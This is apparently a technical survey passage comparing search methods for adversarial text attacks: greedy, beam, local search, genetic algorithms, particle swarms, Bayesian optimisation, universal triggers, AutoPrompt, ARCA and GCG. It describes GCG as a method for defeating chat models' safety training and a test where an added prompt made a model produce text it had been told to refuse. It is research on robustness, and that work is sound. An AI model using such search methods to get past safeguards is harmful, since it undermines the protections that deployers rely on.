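Weak searches are a particular problem in adversarial training, because the classifier only learns from the texts that the search finds. Suppose two typos in a sentence each flip the label, and the gradient ranks the first high and the second low. HotFlip finds the first, and the classifier learns to ignore it. If the second still ranks low, HotFlip never adds it to the training data, so the sentence survives the attack but is still vulnerable. Training could also change the gradients so that they rank harmless typos above harmful ones, without making the harmful ones less effective.

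In Huang and colleagues' experiments with typos in film reviews, adversarial training raised accuracy under HotFlip by 38.4 percentage points but true robust accuracy by only 15.5. The share of all reviews that were vulnerable but survived HotFlip rose from 26.2% to 49.1%. The results do not show whether the gradients became misleading or HotFlip had never found the remaining weaknesses.

Anyone who tested only with HotFlip would also have chosen the less robust classifier. The adversarially trained classifier scored 74.9% under HotFlip, but its true robust accuracy was 25.8%. The verifiably trained classifier scored 73.1% on both measures. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend reporting failed attacks together with the search procedure that produced them. For an adversarially trained model, knowing which search supplied the training examples is just as important.

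Adversarial training did better in the other two tests. With synonyms, it raised accuracy under HotFlip by 5.5 points and true robust accuracy by 4.8. With typos in news stories, it raised accuracy under HotFlip by 10.1 points and true robust accuracy by 16.5. Training on a weak search can therefore produce real robustness, but accuracy under that search doesn't reliably measure how much.

HotFlip's developers also tried adversarial training. According to Jia and colleagues, only a fast heuristic attack was practical during that training, and a search that used more compute could still fool the resulting models.

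Lei and colleagues generated adversarial versions of 20% of their training texts, added them with the correct labels and retrained their classifiers. Their attack first paraphrases whole sentences by greedy search, then uses their gradient-guided method to replace words. Across two types of classifier and three datasets, retraining raised accuracy under this attack by 4.6 to 21.3 percentage points. Accuracy on unaltered texts rose slightly in five of the six cases.

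Even after retraining, none of the classifiers kept more than 54.2% accuracy under attack. Lei and colleagues attacked the retrained classifiers only with the method that had produced the training examples, so some of the improvement may be specific to that method.

Liu and colleagues checked for this by attacking retrained classifiers with a second search. In one experiment on IMDB reviews, they compared the greedy search from PWWS with their own local search. The caption of the results table names BERT as the victim model, but the success rates before retraining match those that the paper reports elsewhere for a convolutional network. Retraining reduced the attack success rates as follows:

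| Search used to attack | Success rate before retraining | Reduction after training on greedy examples | Reduction after training on local-search examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy (PWWS) | 82.84% | 7.40 points | 8.68 points |
| Local search | 85.62% | 5.45 points | 7.46 points |

Training on greedy examples protected the classifier better against greedy search than against local search. The gap between the two attacks' success rates widened from 2.8 to 4.7 points, so testing with greedy search alone would have overstated the improvement. The protection against local search was still about three-quarters as large as the protection against greedy search. Training on examples from local search gave more protection against both attacks, although differences of one or two points could easily change if the classifiers were retrained with different random seeds.

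## Greedy search against other search methods

Greedy search keeps one text at a time and never undoes a change. The main alternatives relax one or both of these rules but usually need more queries. Beam search keeps several texts, local search can undo and swap changes, and genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation combine changes from a population of texts.

### Beam search and local search

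At each step, beam search tests every possible single change to each text it holds and keeps the b highest-scoring results, where b is the beam width. Exact greedy search is beam search with b = 1.

A beam search of width two succeeds in the earlier three-word case where exact greedy search fails. In that case, the log-odds start at −2 and at most two changes are allowed. Substitution a gains 1.0 alone, while b and c gain only 0.2 each, but only b and c together flip the label. The beam keeps a and, because b and c tie, one of those two. If it keeps b, the second round tests a with b, a with c, and b with c, and the last pair reaches +0.5. Keeping c leads to the same pair. By then the beam has tested all six permitted texts, so in this example it saves no tests over exhaustive search.

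The local search of Liu and colleagues has three kinds of move. An insertion adds a substitution, a deletion restores an original word, and an exchange removes one substitution and adds another. Each round makes the single move that raises the score most, and the search stops when no move raises it. Suppose the search has reached the text with substitutions a and b. Removing either one lowers the score, and the limit on substitutions rules out adding another, but exchanging a for c gives the text with b and c, which flips the label.

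This works only if an exchange can remove a substitution at one position and add one at another, which the formal algorithm allows. However, Liu and colleagues' example replaces one substitute with another for the same word, and their estimate of the queries per round fits only this narrower kind of exchange. It would not help here, because a, b and c are at different positions, but it would fix the other earlier failure, in which exact greedy search chose the wrong substitute at position A.

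Adding one more misleading word makes both methods fail. Suppose d, at a fourth position, gains 0.9 alone, 1.9 with a, and 1.1 with b or c. The beam of width two now keeps a and d in the first round, so it never tests b with c and ends with a score of −0.1. Local search also reaches a and d. Exchanging either of them for b or c lowers the score, and reaching b and c, the successful pair, would require replacing both words at once. A beam of width three would succeed, but it would fail too if there were a third misleading word.

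Finding a larger group of changes that work together requires a wider beam, even with only one misleading word. Suppose the limit is three changes. Changing b, c or e alone gains 0.2, changing any two of them gains 0.4, and changing all three gains 2.5. Changing the misleading word, a, along with one or two of them adds 1.0. In the second round, the three pairs that include a all outrank the three that don't, so the beam needs a width of at least four to keep a pair that can grow into the trio.

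### Genetic algorithms and particle swarms

Yoo and colleagues tested a genetic algorithm that Alzantot and colleagues proposed in 2018. It makes 60 copies of the text and replaces one randomly chosen word in each with the best substitute for that word. In each generation, it picks pairs of parents, favouring texts with high scores, and builds a child by taking each word from either parent at random. It then changes one more random word in the child. It also keeps the best text so far unchanged, and stops after 20 generations if it has not succeeded.

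A genetic algorithm can combine changes that arose separately. If one parent contains only change b and the other only change c, their child inherits both with probability 1/4. But the algorithm picks texts containing change a as parents more often, because they score higher.

Particle swarm optimisation was developed for numerical problems. It moves a group of points through space, pulling each one towards the best position it has visited and the best position any point has visited. In the version for text by Zang and colleagues (2020), the algorithm copies words into each text from that text's best earlier version and from the best text in the group. It also makes one random substitution in the text, chosen after testing the possible substitutions at every position.

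That last step takes many queries. With 60 texts, 20 rounds and eight substitutes per word, the genetic algorithm needs roughly 10,000 queries, whatever the length of the text. The swarm could need almost 2 million for a 200-word text, although most searches succeed long before that.

### Results with the search space held fixed

A comparison between search methods is fair only if they use the same substitutes and constraints. TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than Alzantot and colleagues had, but TextFooler also had looser constraints. Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler's greedy search and Alzantot's genetic algorithm against BERT on short film reviews. With TextFooler's constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded 95.0% of the time and greedy search 91.1%, but the genetic algorithm used 42 times as many queries. With the strict constraints of TFAdjusted, the success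 rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, and the genetic algorithm used 164 times as many queries.

Yoo and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on up to three datasets, taking substitutes from word embeddings, the thesaurus WordNet, or HowNet, a database that links words through shared units of meaning. They tested 15 settings in total and did not limit the number of queries. The table shows three of the BERT settings, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

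| Search | Yelp, embeddings | Film reviews, embeddings | Film reviews, HowNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) |
| Ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) |
| PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 21.0% (41) | 73.6% (205) |
| Exact greedy | 39.5% (810) | 20.6% (35) | 78.6% (214) |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 21.8% (516) | 80.0% (1,670) |
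| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 21.8% (2,413) | 82.4% (2,039) |

On Yelp, a beam of width eight gains 3.2 percentage points over exact greedy search but uses about seven times as many queries. The particle swarm gains 7.7 points and uses 25 times as many. These query averages cover only each method's successful attacks, so the stronger searches' averages include harder texts, which somewhat exaggerates the difference in queries.

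Across all 15 settings, exact greedy search scored an average of 3.4 points below the best method in each setting. The largest gap was 11.7 points, behind the particle swarm on Yelp with WordNet synonyms. The swarm's advantage was mostly on long texts. It beat beam search of width eight by an average of 2.8 points on Yelp, but by only 0.1 points on the two datasets of shorter texts.

The genetic algorithm used more queries than the wide beam in 11 settings but had a higher success rate in only one. On Yelp with embedding-based synonyms, it even did worse than exact greedy search. It randomly chooses which words to change, so in a long review it probably uses many of its 20 generations changing words that hardly matter.

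Ranking positions only once can work much less well than searching greedily. On film reviews with HowNet, ranking by deletion fell 25 points short of exact greedy search. The likely cause is the constraint on similarity to the original, which allows few changes to a short review. A ranked search that starts with the wrong words may use up those changes before it reaches the right ones. PWWS uses measured gains in its ranking and made up 20 of the 25 points, which fits this explanation. On the longer Yelp reviews, where each change affects overall similarity less, ranking by deletion with HowNet fell only 1.3 points short.

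The printed pseudocode for the ranked search stops at the first word with no permitted substitute, which is probably a mistake. The experiments can't have worked this way. Most words have no substitute under the strict embedding constraint, so a search in random order would usually have stopped almost immediately.

### How much undoing changes helps

Liu and colleagues replaced the original search method in five published attacks with local search and kept each attack's substitutes. Local search had the higher success rate in 25 of 26 settings. Against BERT on short film reviews, TextFooler's ranked search succeeded on 78.59% of texts with an average of 128 queries, and local search succeeded on 92.94% with 614.

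This might suggest that undoing changes is very useful. But local search also tests every position in every round, as exact greedy search does and ranked search does not. An appendix separates the two effects by comparing local search with exact greedy search, using HowNet substitutes. The particle swarm figures are averages over ten runs from the main experiments:

| Victim model and dataset | Exact greedy | Local search | Particle swarm |
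| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, IMDB | 99.83% (2,103) | 99.93% (2,220) | 99.84% (3,613) |
| BERT, IMDB | 91.21% (3,967) | 94.16% (4,332) | 94.78% (5,375) |
| LSTM, SST-2 | 93.56% (257) | 94.07% (295) | 93.71% (1,269) |
| BERT, SST-2 | 88.65% (266) | 88.90% (343) | 89.40% (1,642) |
| LSTM, SNLI | 74.48% (173) | 74.71% (246) | 72.83% (2,931) |
| BERT, SNLI | 75.78% (174) | 76.43% (233) | 76.39% (2,151) |

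Exact greedy search's success rate is less than 0.7 percentage points below local search's in five of the six settings and 2.95 points below it in the other. Some of these gaps are too small to interpret. For BERT on SST-2, local search's success rate is 89.57% in the main results but 88.90% in the appendix, and this difference is larger than local search's lead over greedy search.

Most of the 14-point gain over TextFooler's search therefore probably came from retesting every position in each round, rather than from deletions and exchanges. The evidence is indirect, because Liu and colleagues did not run exact greedy search with TextFooler's synonyms.

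They also prove a bound for local search, which applies to any text that no insertion, deletion or exchange can improve. They conclude that if the score is submodular and some word has at least three substitutes, such a text scores at least half as much as the best permitted text. However, their argument gives a score of zero to impossible texts that contain two substitutes for the same word, and this rule breaks submodularity. If the score is also monotone, their other steps prove the guarantee of one half without that rule. Exact greedy search has the same guarantee under the same conditions.

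The bound also holds for scores that are not submodular, but with a penalty subtracted. The penalty is the largest extra gain that any two substitutions produce together, beyond the sum of their separate gains, times a multiplier that grows with the size of the search space. For a 20-word text with eight substitutes per word, the multiplier is about 620 if local search and the best solution each change four words and have no substitution in common. If even one pair of substitutions then gains an extra 0.002 in probability, the penalty exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Liu and colleagues calculated a useful guarantee of nearly 0.5 for one film-review sentence, but that result is unlikely to be typical.

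### Can the benchmarks rank search methods?

In the table from Yoo and colleagues, three very different search methods using embedding-based synonyms each succeeded on 21.8% of film reviews. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) argues that such benchmarks require too little searching.

They attacked BERT under the same constraints with a very simple method. The method goes through the text in random order, inserts a random permitted substitute at each position and keeps it if the score rises. If the label has not flipped by the end, it goes through the text again. This succeeded on 17.3% of film reviews with an average of 15 queries, while exact greedy search succeeded on 20.6% with an average of 35. On SNLI, the random method succeeded on 18.7% and exact greedy search on 19.9%. The comparison slightly favours the random method, because it could change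 the same word repeatedly and the others could not.

The strict constraints explain much of this. A substitute's embedding must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word's. Berger and colleagues found that the 65,713 tokens in the embedding vocabulary have an average of 0.72 neighbours that similar. Among tokens with any such neighbours, the average was 2.63, so only about 27% of tokens have any. The constraints on sentence similarity and part of speech remove still more options.

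If a 20-word review matched these averages, five or six of its words would have substitutes, giving roughly a thousand altered versions. The particle swarm averaged 2,413 queries on such reviews, so testing every version would often have taken fewer queries. The shared success rate of 21.8% is probably close to the highest any search could reach. Exact greedy search was 1.2 percentage points lower, a difference of six of the 500 reviews.

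Success rates are no more informative without the constraints. Exact greedy search, beam search and the particle swarm then all succeeded on 100% of film reviews, and repeated random choice succeeded on 98.7% while using 16 queries, compared with 1,112 for greedy search. But greedy search changed 9.2% of the words and repeated random choice changed 37.5%, so a limit of 10% or 15% on the share of words changed would have produced a gap between their success rates.

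To help guard against both problems, Liu and colleagues used only texts of 10 to 100 words, because very short texts may have no successful change to find and very long ones are too easy to attack. They also counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than a quarter of the words.

Berger and colleagues conclude that search is not always necessary, and their results support this for short texts with few substitutes. But they did not test Yelp, where the particle swarm beat random order by 17 points with the same embedding-based synonyms. Long reviews have many possible combinations of substitutes even when most words have none. A benchmark can therefore rank search methods on long texts. It can also rank them on short texts if it reports the number of changed words or compares each method with a full enumeration.

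### Bayesian optimisation

A higher success rate does not always take more queries, although the results so far suggest that it does. In *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) achieved a higher success rate than ranked greedy search with fewer queries. Their method uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores of the texts tested so far. The model predicts the score of each untested text and how uncertain that prediction is. The search then tests the texts with the highest expected improvement over the best one so far, and updates the model.

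The model bases its predictions on how similar texts are. Each position i where two texts differ multiplies their similarity by e^(−1/β_i), where the model learns β_i from the queries. If β_i is 10, a difference at that position lowers the similarity by only about 10%, so the model predicts nearly the same score for two texts that differ only there. If β_i is 1, the similarity falls by 63%. The search therefore updates its estimates of which words matter as it makes more queries, whereas a ranked search ranks the words once at the start.

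The time needed to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of queries, so Lee and colleagues divide long texts into blocks of 40 words and use only a sample of past queries. After finding a text that fools the target model, the search continues for a while to look for one with fewer changes.

These results are for BERT, and both methods in each row use the same substitutes. The query counts are averages over all attacked texts, including those where the attack failed.

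| Dataset and baseline | Baseline | Bayesian optimisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AG News, PWWS | 57.1% (367) | 77.4% (217) |
| AG News, TextFooler | 84.7% (346) | 96.0% (154) |
| AG News, particle swarm | 67.2% (65,860) | 70.8% (5,176) |
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 89.2% (115) | 95.7% (67) |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 99.1% (712) | 99.6% (339) |

Bayesian optimisation also changed fewer words than the baseline in all five comparisons. The main experiments do not include exact greedy search, so they don't show how much of the gain in success would have come from testing every position in each round. Exact greedy search would be very unlikely to use as few queries, though. The Bayesian method can still get stuck, because it looks for its next candidates among texts one change away from the best text so far.

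### Recent comparisons

In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) compared ways of finding the most influential word, testing them on newer victim models, including Llama 3, T5 and DeBERTa. The standard method deletes every word in turn. Their main alternative deletes whole sentences first, then looks for the word within the most influential sentence.

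On IMDB reviews, the standard method of deleting each word in turn succeeded on 98% of texts for Llama 3, with 430 queries. The alternative with the fewest queries also reached 98%, with 415. For DistilBERT, the sentence method cut the average from 425 queries to 362, but the attack then changed 9% of the words instead of 7%. Belde and colleagues illustrate their savings with a fall from 484 queries to 362, but the 484 is for an earlier method that repeatedly halves the text. The alternatives were clearly more successful in one case, GPT-2 on IMDB, where several reached 98% or 99%, compared with 90% for the standard method.

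Beam search looks much stronger in Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. One of the models they attacked was an adversarially trained version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. On propaganda detection, the ranked attack BERT-ATTACK fooled it on 32% of texts and the beam attack on 97%. On rumour detection, the figures were 41% and 87%.

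However, the beam attack could also delete words and took its substitutes from a different language model, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the search method. Human judges found that 7% of a sample of its altered texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Fazla and colleagues suggest that the language model often proposed words that fitted the sentence but changed its meaning, including antonyms, and that deletions broke the grammar.

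*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) reports that a genetic algorithm lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%, while the ranked attack BAE lowered it to 36.5%. This does not show that the genetic algorithm is the better search, because the genetic algorithm's attack also drew on different substitutes, did not require the same part of speech or a minimum similarity, and changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 13.7% for BAE.

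None of these comparisons repeats the test by Yoo and colleagues on a recent model, with exact greedy search, beam search and the particle swarm all using the same substitutes. The newest victim model in these comparisons is Llama 3, from 2024, and Belde and colleagues varied only the choice of word. It is therefore unclear whether greedy search falls further behind the other methods on larger models.

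### Why greedy search became the default

The main reason to use ranked greedy search is that it needs far fewer queries. At a thousand queries a second, 1,000 successful attacks on Yelp reviews would take about three minutes with deletion ranking and more than five and a half hours with the particle swarm. This difference matters most in adversarial training, which needs many altered texts. When Yoo and colleagues limited the number of queries, the ranked searches succeeded most often under low limits on both review datasets, but exact greedy search and beam search overtook them as the limit rose. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranked greedy search for long inputs or when time is short, and beam search or the particle swarm otherwise.

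Greedy search also gives the same result every time if the victim model is deterministic, apart from the handling of ties, so one run is enough. Liu and colleagues had to run the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm ten times each. In one setting, the genetic algorithm's success rate had a standard deviation of 1.08 points, which is at least as large as many of the differences between search methods.

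Exact greedy search also has no settings of its own to tune, and beam search has only one. The particle swarm method of Zang and colleagues has eight, including the population size and the number of rounds. Lee and colleagues set the query limit for the final stage of Bayesian optimisation between 20 and 200, depending on the dataset and the baseline. Such settings make results harder to reproduce. For example, Singh and colleagues give their population size as 60 in the text and 20 in the table of settings.

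Exact greedy search usually does only slightly worse than the other search methods it has been measured against. Yoo and colleagues suggest this may be because transformers' scores are approximately submodular. However, those other methods are also imperfect and may miss the same texts, so exact greedy search could fall further short of the true worst case. Ranked greedy search did 25 points worse in one setting, so the case for using it depends more on its needing fewer queries.

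Ranked search was also the usual choice before these comparisons appeared, and later work has tended to keep using it. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025), on attacks that alter a model's explanation of its prediction, takes ranked greedy search from earlier work. It adds a genetic algorithm because the earlier searches were not designed to find the smallest possible changes.

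To measure robustness, a tester can run greedy search first and use a more computationally demanding search only on the texts where greedy search fails. Greedy search can also succeed on a few texts where the stronger search fails. In the AG News test on BERT, PWWS fooled the model on 267 of 500 texts and Bayesian optimisation on 363, but PWWS succeeded on five texts where Bayesian optimisation had failed.

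## Greedy token search in language models

The searches described so far replace words in an existing text and are designed to preserve its meaning. When the text is a prompt for a language model, the search can usually put any token in the vocabulary in any position, and the result doesn't have to make sense. The score is usually the probability that the model responds with a chosen output.

With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible prompts and about a million possible single-token changes to each. Exact greedy search would test all of these changes in every round, so a hundred rounds would take more than a day at a thousand queries a second. Most methods for this problem therefore use the gradient to shortlist tokens and test only some of them with the model.

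Greedy token search in language models drops the rule that each position changes at most once, because the text no longer has to keep its original meaning. A typical search starts with filler tokens and replaces them repeatedly, which makes it closer to coordinate descent than to exact greedy search. The guarantees for submodular scores don't cover it, because their proofs assume that the search adds changes without overwriting earlier ones.

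### One trigger for many inputs

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short token sequences that cause the same wrong prediction whatever input they are attached to. The search averages each token's score over a batch of inputs, so a token only helps if it works on many of them.

The trigger starts as a repeated filler word such as "the". The search goes through the trigger's positions from left to right. At each position, it shortlists tokens with the first-order estimate, using the average gradient over the batch. It then tests the shortlisted tokens and keeps the best sequence. It can also keep several sequences, as in beam search.

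Against a sentiment classifier, a three-word trigger lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. One word lowered it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. Testing more candidates at each position greatly improved the results. Keeping several sequences during the search made little difference against classifiers but helped substantially against models that answer questions about a passage. In one of those attacks, on "why" questions, shuffling the trigger's words cut the success rate from 31.6% to an average of 1.7%. On "who" questions, it fell only from 34.4% to 27.8%.

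The triggers also exposed a bias that the models had learned from the dataset. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single negative word to the second sentence made one model label 99.4% of true entailments as contradictions. Wallace and colleagues then measured how strongly each word in the training data is associated with each label. All ten trigger words they list for "contradiction" were in the top 3% for that label. This bias explains why the same words also fooled a model that the search had never queried.

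### Prompts that perform a task

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used almost the same search to make BERT and RoBERTa, which predict a missing word, give correct answers. To classify a film review, AutoPrompt adds a few trigger tokens and a blank after it, then compares the model's probabilities for the blank across words associated with each label. The search chooses trigger tokens that make the correct label as likely as possible on training examples.

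Each round computes the gradient on one batch of examples and tests the shortlist on a different batch. The method uses separate development data to choose which prompt from the whole search to keep. This reduces the risk of choosing a token that scored well by chance on a single batch.

The best prompt for RoBERTa put "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. It reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a handwritten prompt containing "this movie was". For BERT, the search raised accuracy from 63.2% to 82.3%. Shin and colleagues wrote only one manual prompt for this task, so a better handwritten one might have narrowed the gap. They say their method is sometimes brittle and attribute this to searching greedily over such a large space.

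They also searched for prompts that retrieve facts, such as a person's place of birth. With these prompts, BERT gave the right answer 43.3% of the time, compared with 31.1% with handwritten prompts. They concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had shown.

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) showed that part of this gain comes from the search's training examples. No test fact appears among those examples, but the two sets share patterns, such as a few answers being much more common than others. AutoPrompt's prompt for the position a person held produced "bishop" for every person in the test.

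To measure the effect, Zhong and colleagues trained simple models, including versions of BERT with some or all of their parameters reset to random values, on the same examples. They called a test fact easy if any of these models predicted it. On easy facts, AutoPrompt scored 68.2% and the handwritten prompts 41.5%. On the rest, the scores were 26.7% and 24.3%. Most of AutoPrompt's advantage is therefore on facts that a model could guess without learning them in pretraining. BERT may still have learned many of the easy facts in pretraining, so the scores don't show how many answers were guesses. A later survey, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), also describes it as unclear whether optimised prompts reveal knowledge or add it.

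### Searching for the prompt and the output together

In an audit, the tester may not know which output to look for. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA, which can search for a prompt and an output at the same time, such as a French prompt that the model continues in English. The score is the log-probability of the output given the prompt, plus a measure of the behaviour, which in this example is how French the prompt is and how English the output is.

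ARCA cycles through the positions in the prompt and output, updating one token at a time. At each position, it ranks the whole vocabulary by estimated score, computes the exact score for the top-ranked tokens and keeps the best one.

A token's input embedding affects the probabilities of later tokens but not its own. For the last output token, the gradient of the log-probability is therefore zero, so AutoPrompt's estimate ignores whether the model would produce that token. ARCA computes this log-probability exactly for every token in the vocabulary with one run of the model. On the French and German tasks, ARCA found some solutions and AutoPrompt found none.

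The second is that ARCA averages the gradients at several random tokens instead of using only the gradient at the current one. In the earlier example with the score v − v², the slope at the current word is 1, which makes the substitute at 1.5 look better than the one at 0.4. The slopes at 1.5 and 0.4 are −2 and 0.2, and their average of −0.9 correctly ranks the substitute at 0.4 first.

When the output is fixed, only the averaging matters. Jones and colleagues tested this by searching for prompts that a model completes with the name of a particular US senator. These are the average success rates:

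| Model and permitted tokens | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, any | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2, lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
| GPT-J, any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J, lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

Some of the prompts exposed factual errors. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with the name of John Cornyn, who represents Texas.

A failed search is hard to interpret because some outputs may be impossible to produce with any prompt of the permitted length. Jones and colleagues therefore also reported success rates for only the outputs that at least one run of any method had produced. For three-token outputs from GPT-2, ARCA's rate was 58% and AutoPrompt's was 29%. These rates still exclude achievable outputs that every method missed, and ARCA missed most of the known solutions in the tests described earlier.

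### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, in 2023 to attack the safety training of chat models. Researchers have since used it as a general optimiser. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for the current prompt and shortlist the tokens with the best estimated effect at each position.
2. Draw a random batch of single-token changes from the shortlists.
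3. Run the model on each changed prompt to get its true score.
4. Keep the best of these prompts and start the next round from it.

Published descriptions differ on whether each change in the batch has its own random position or all of them share one. Some also don't make clear whether the current prompt is compared with the new ones when the next prompt is chosen. If it isn't, a round can lower the score, so the program should record the best prompt found so far.

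Exact greedy search always makes the best available change, but GCG rarely does, because it tests only a random sample of the shortlisted changes. If the prompt has 10 positions and each shortlist has 512 tokens, a round that tests 32 of the 5,120 changes has a 0.6% chance of including the best one. On average, the best of the 32 ranks in about the top 3% of all 5,120, which is usually enough to make progress. Because the sampling is random, two runs from the same starting prompt can end with different prompts.

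### Measuring memorised text

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, use GCG to test whether a language model has memorised a passage. They count the passage as memorised if some shorter prompt makes the model reproduce it exactly. They measure the ratio of the passage's length to that of the shortest such prompt, both in tokens. If the shortest prompt that produces a 30-token quotation has 6 tokens, the ratio is 5.

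The MiniPrompt program starts with five random tokens and runs GCG for up to 200 rounds. If GCG finds a prompt that works, MiniPrompt tries again with one fewer token. If GCG fails, MiniPrompt adds five tokens and allows more rounds.

A high ratio proves that a short prompt exists, but GCG can miss short prompts, so the measured ratio is a lower limit. If GCG found only a 12-token prompt for the quotation, the ratio would be 2.5 instead of 5. Because a low ratio might only mean that the search failed, a model on which GCG works badly will appear to have memorised less when models are compared.

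Schwarzschild and colleagues found high ratios for many famous quotations and low ones for text published after the models' training. In one test, they instructed a chat model not to give famous quotations. The model then refused an ordinary request for one, but MiniPrompt still found a short addition that made it produce the quotation, so the refusal did not show that the model had lost the text. The ratio is harder to interpret in this test because it counts only the added tokens, and the fixed part of the prompt already contained a request for a famous quotation.

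### Finding what activates a feature

To learn what an internal feature of a language model responds to, researchers can run the model on a large collection of texts and look at those that activate the feature most. They can also search for a prompt that activates it as strongly as possible, using the activation as the score.

Cardoso and colleagues tested GCG on this task and then built a method called ADAPT to fix its weaknesses. They used 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into many features. They divided each activation by the feature's strongest activation in a reference dataset, so a ratio above 1 means that the search found text that activated the feature more strongly than any text in the dataset.

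They attribute many of GCG's failures to local optima. For example, suppose a feature's activation is 5 for "New York", 8 for "Los Angeles", and 1 for "New Angeles" or "Los York". A search that has reached "New York" cannot get to "Los Angeles" without the activation first falling to 1, and GCG would normally have a better candidate than that in its batch.

Cardoso and colleagues tested how much GCG's outcome depends on chance and on the starting text by running it on 50 mostly difficult features. For each feature, they started three runs from one model-written prompt and three from a string of random tokens. Runs from the same start often ended far apart, with a median range of 0.20 on the ratio scale. The model-written start gave the better result in 62% of comparisons.

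This shows that GCG is unreliable on these features, but the comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of the better starting prompt. They chose the two prompts with the best and worst average results in the main experiment, which included the same 50 features. They also did not check whether the final prompts were local optima. A run of 50 rounds with 32 candidates per round tests 1,600 changes, while a 10-token prompt has about 2.5 million possible single-token changes in Gemma's vocabulary. Some runs may have stopped at a prompt that an untested token would have improved. A longer search would help in those runs, but not in runs that had reached a local optimum.

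ADAPT changes the search in three ways:

- It finds its starting prompts with beam search. Several separate beams begin with single tokens and grow by adding tokens that the model considers likely, either at the end or in the middle.
- In each round it either makes GCG's gradient-guided changes or replaces tokens with ones that the model considers likely in that position. The second kind needs no gradient and can find good tokens that the gradient ranks too low.
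- It divides its prompts into three groups and always keeps the best prompts in each. Without this rule, small variations on one successful prompt could soon replace all the others.

ADAPT also penalises unnatural text, but mainly in later rounds. Cardoso and colleagues compared it with GCG and two other methods. BEAST is a beam search that adds tokens to the end of the prompt and uses no gradients. EPO is an evolutionary version of GCG that also rewards natural text. For each pair of methods, the table shows the share of features on which the first reached a higher activation than the second:

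| Pair of methods | First method higher |
| --- | --- |
| ADAPT against BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT against EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT against GCG | 70.4% |
| GCG against EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG against BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST against EPO | 50.2% |

GCG did better than BEAST in early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two methods often failed on different features, which helps explain why combining them works. ADAPT's average activation roughly matched or exceeded every other method's in all six layers. EPO scored low partly because the comparison counts only activation, while EPO also optimises for natural text.

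The comparison does not clearly give each method the same amount of computation. Under the printed settings, GCG tests about 9,600 prompts per feature, if each of its six parallel prompts gets 32 candidates per round. ADAPT's main search tests a similar number or somewhat more, but its beam search first tests at least another 13,000 or so, most of them shorter. GCG might close some of the gap if it used that extra computation for more starting prompts. Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per run without separating the methods. They also did not remove ADAPT's components one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

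Prompts that produced a higher activation were usually more informative. Three raters, one of them an author, judged how clearly prompts for 60 features showed the pattern that each feature responds to. The ratings of GCG's prompts had a correlation of 0.645 with the activation ratio, and the raters scored ADAPT's prompts significantly higher than GCG's. ADAPT can also search for a prompt that activates two features at once. For one feature that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, its prompt included "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark.

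### Continuous relaxations and the cost of rounding

Another approach lets each position hold any vector or a mixture of tokens, optimises with ordinary gradient steps, and then converts the result back into tokens. The conversion can lose much of what the optimisation gained.

For example, suppose each token's embedding is a single number v, and the only tokens are at 0 and 3. The score peaks at 10 when v = 2, and falls by 9 for each unit above that and by 2 for each unit below. Gradient steps find v = 2, and rounding to the nearest token gives the one at 3, which scores 1, while the token at 0 scores 6. Being close to the best vector doesn't guarantee a good score, and with thousands of tokens and many dimensions, the nearest token may not be very close.

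*Projected gradient descent* rounds to a token after every step, so if the steps are small, each one returns to the same token and the search never moves. Wallace and colleagues tried a version of this method for their triggers and found that it converged more slowly than the first-order estimate, which moves directly to another token.

*PEZ* avoids this problem by keeping the unrounded vector between steps. It computes the gradient at the rounded prompt but applies the step to the unrounded one, so small steps add up. For example, if two tokens are at 0 and 1 and each step moves 0.1 from the first towards the second, rounding after every step always returns to 0, while PEZ switches to the second token after six steps.

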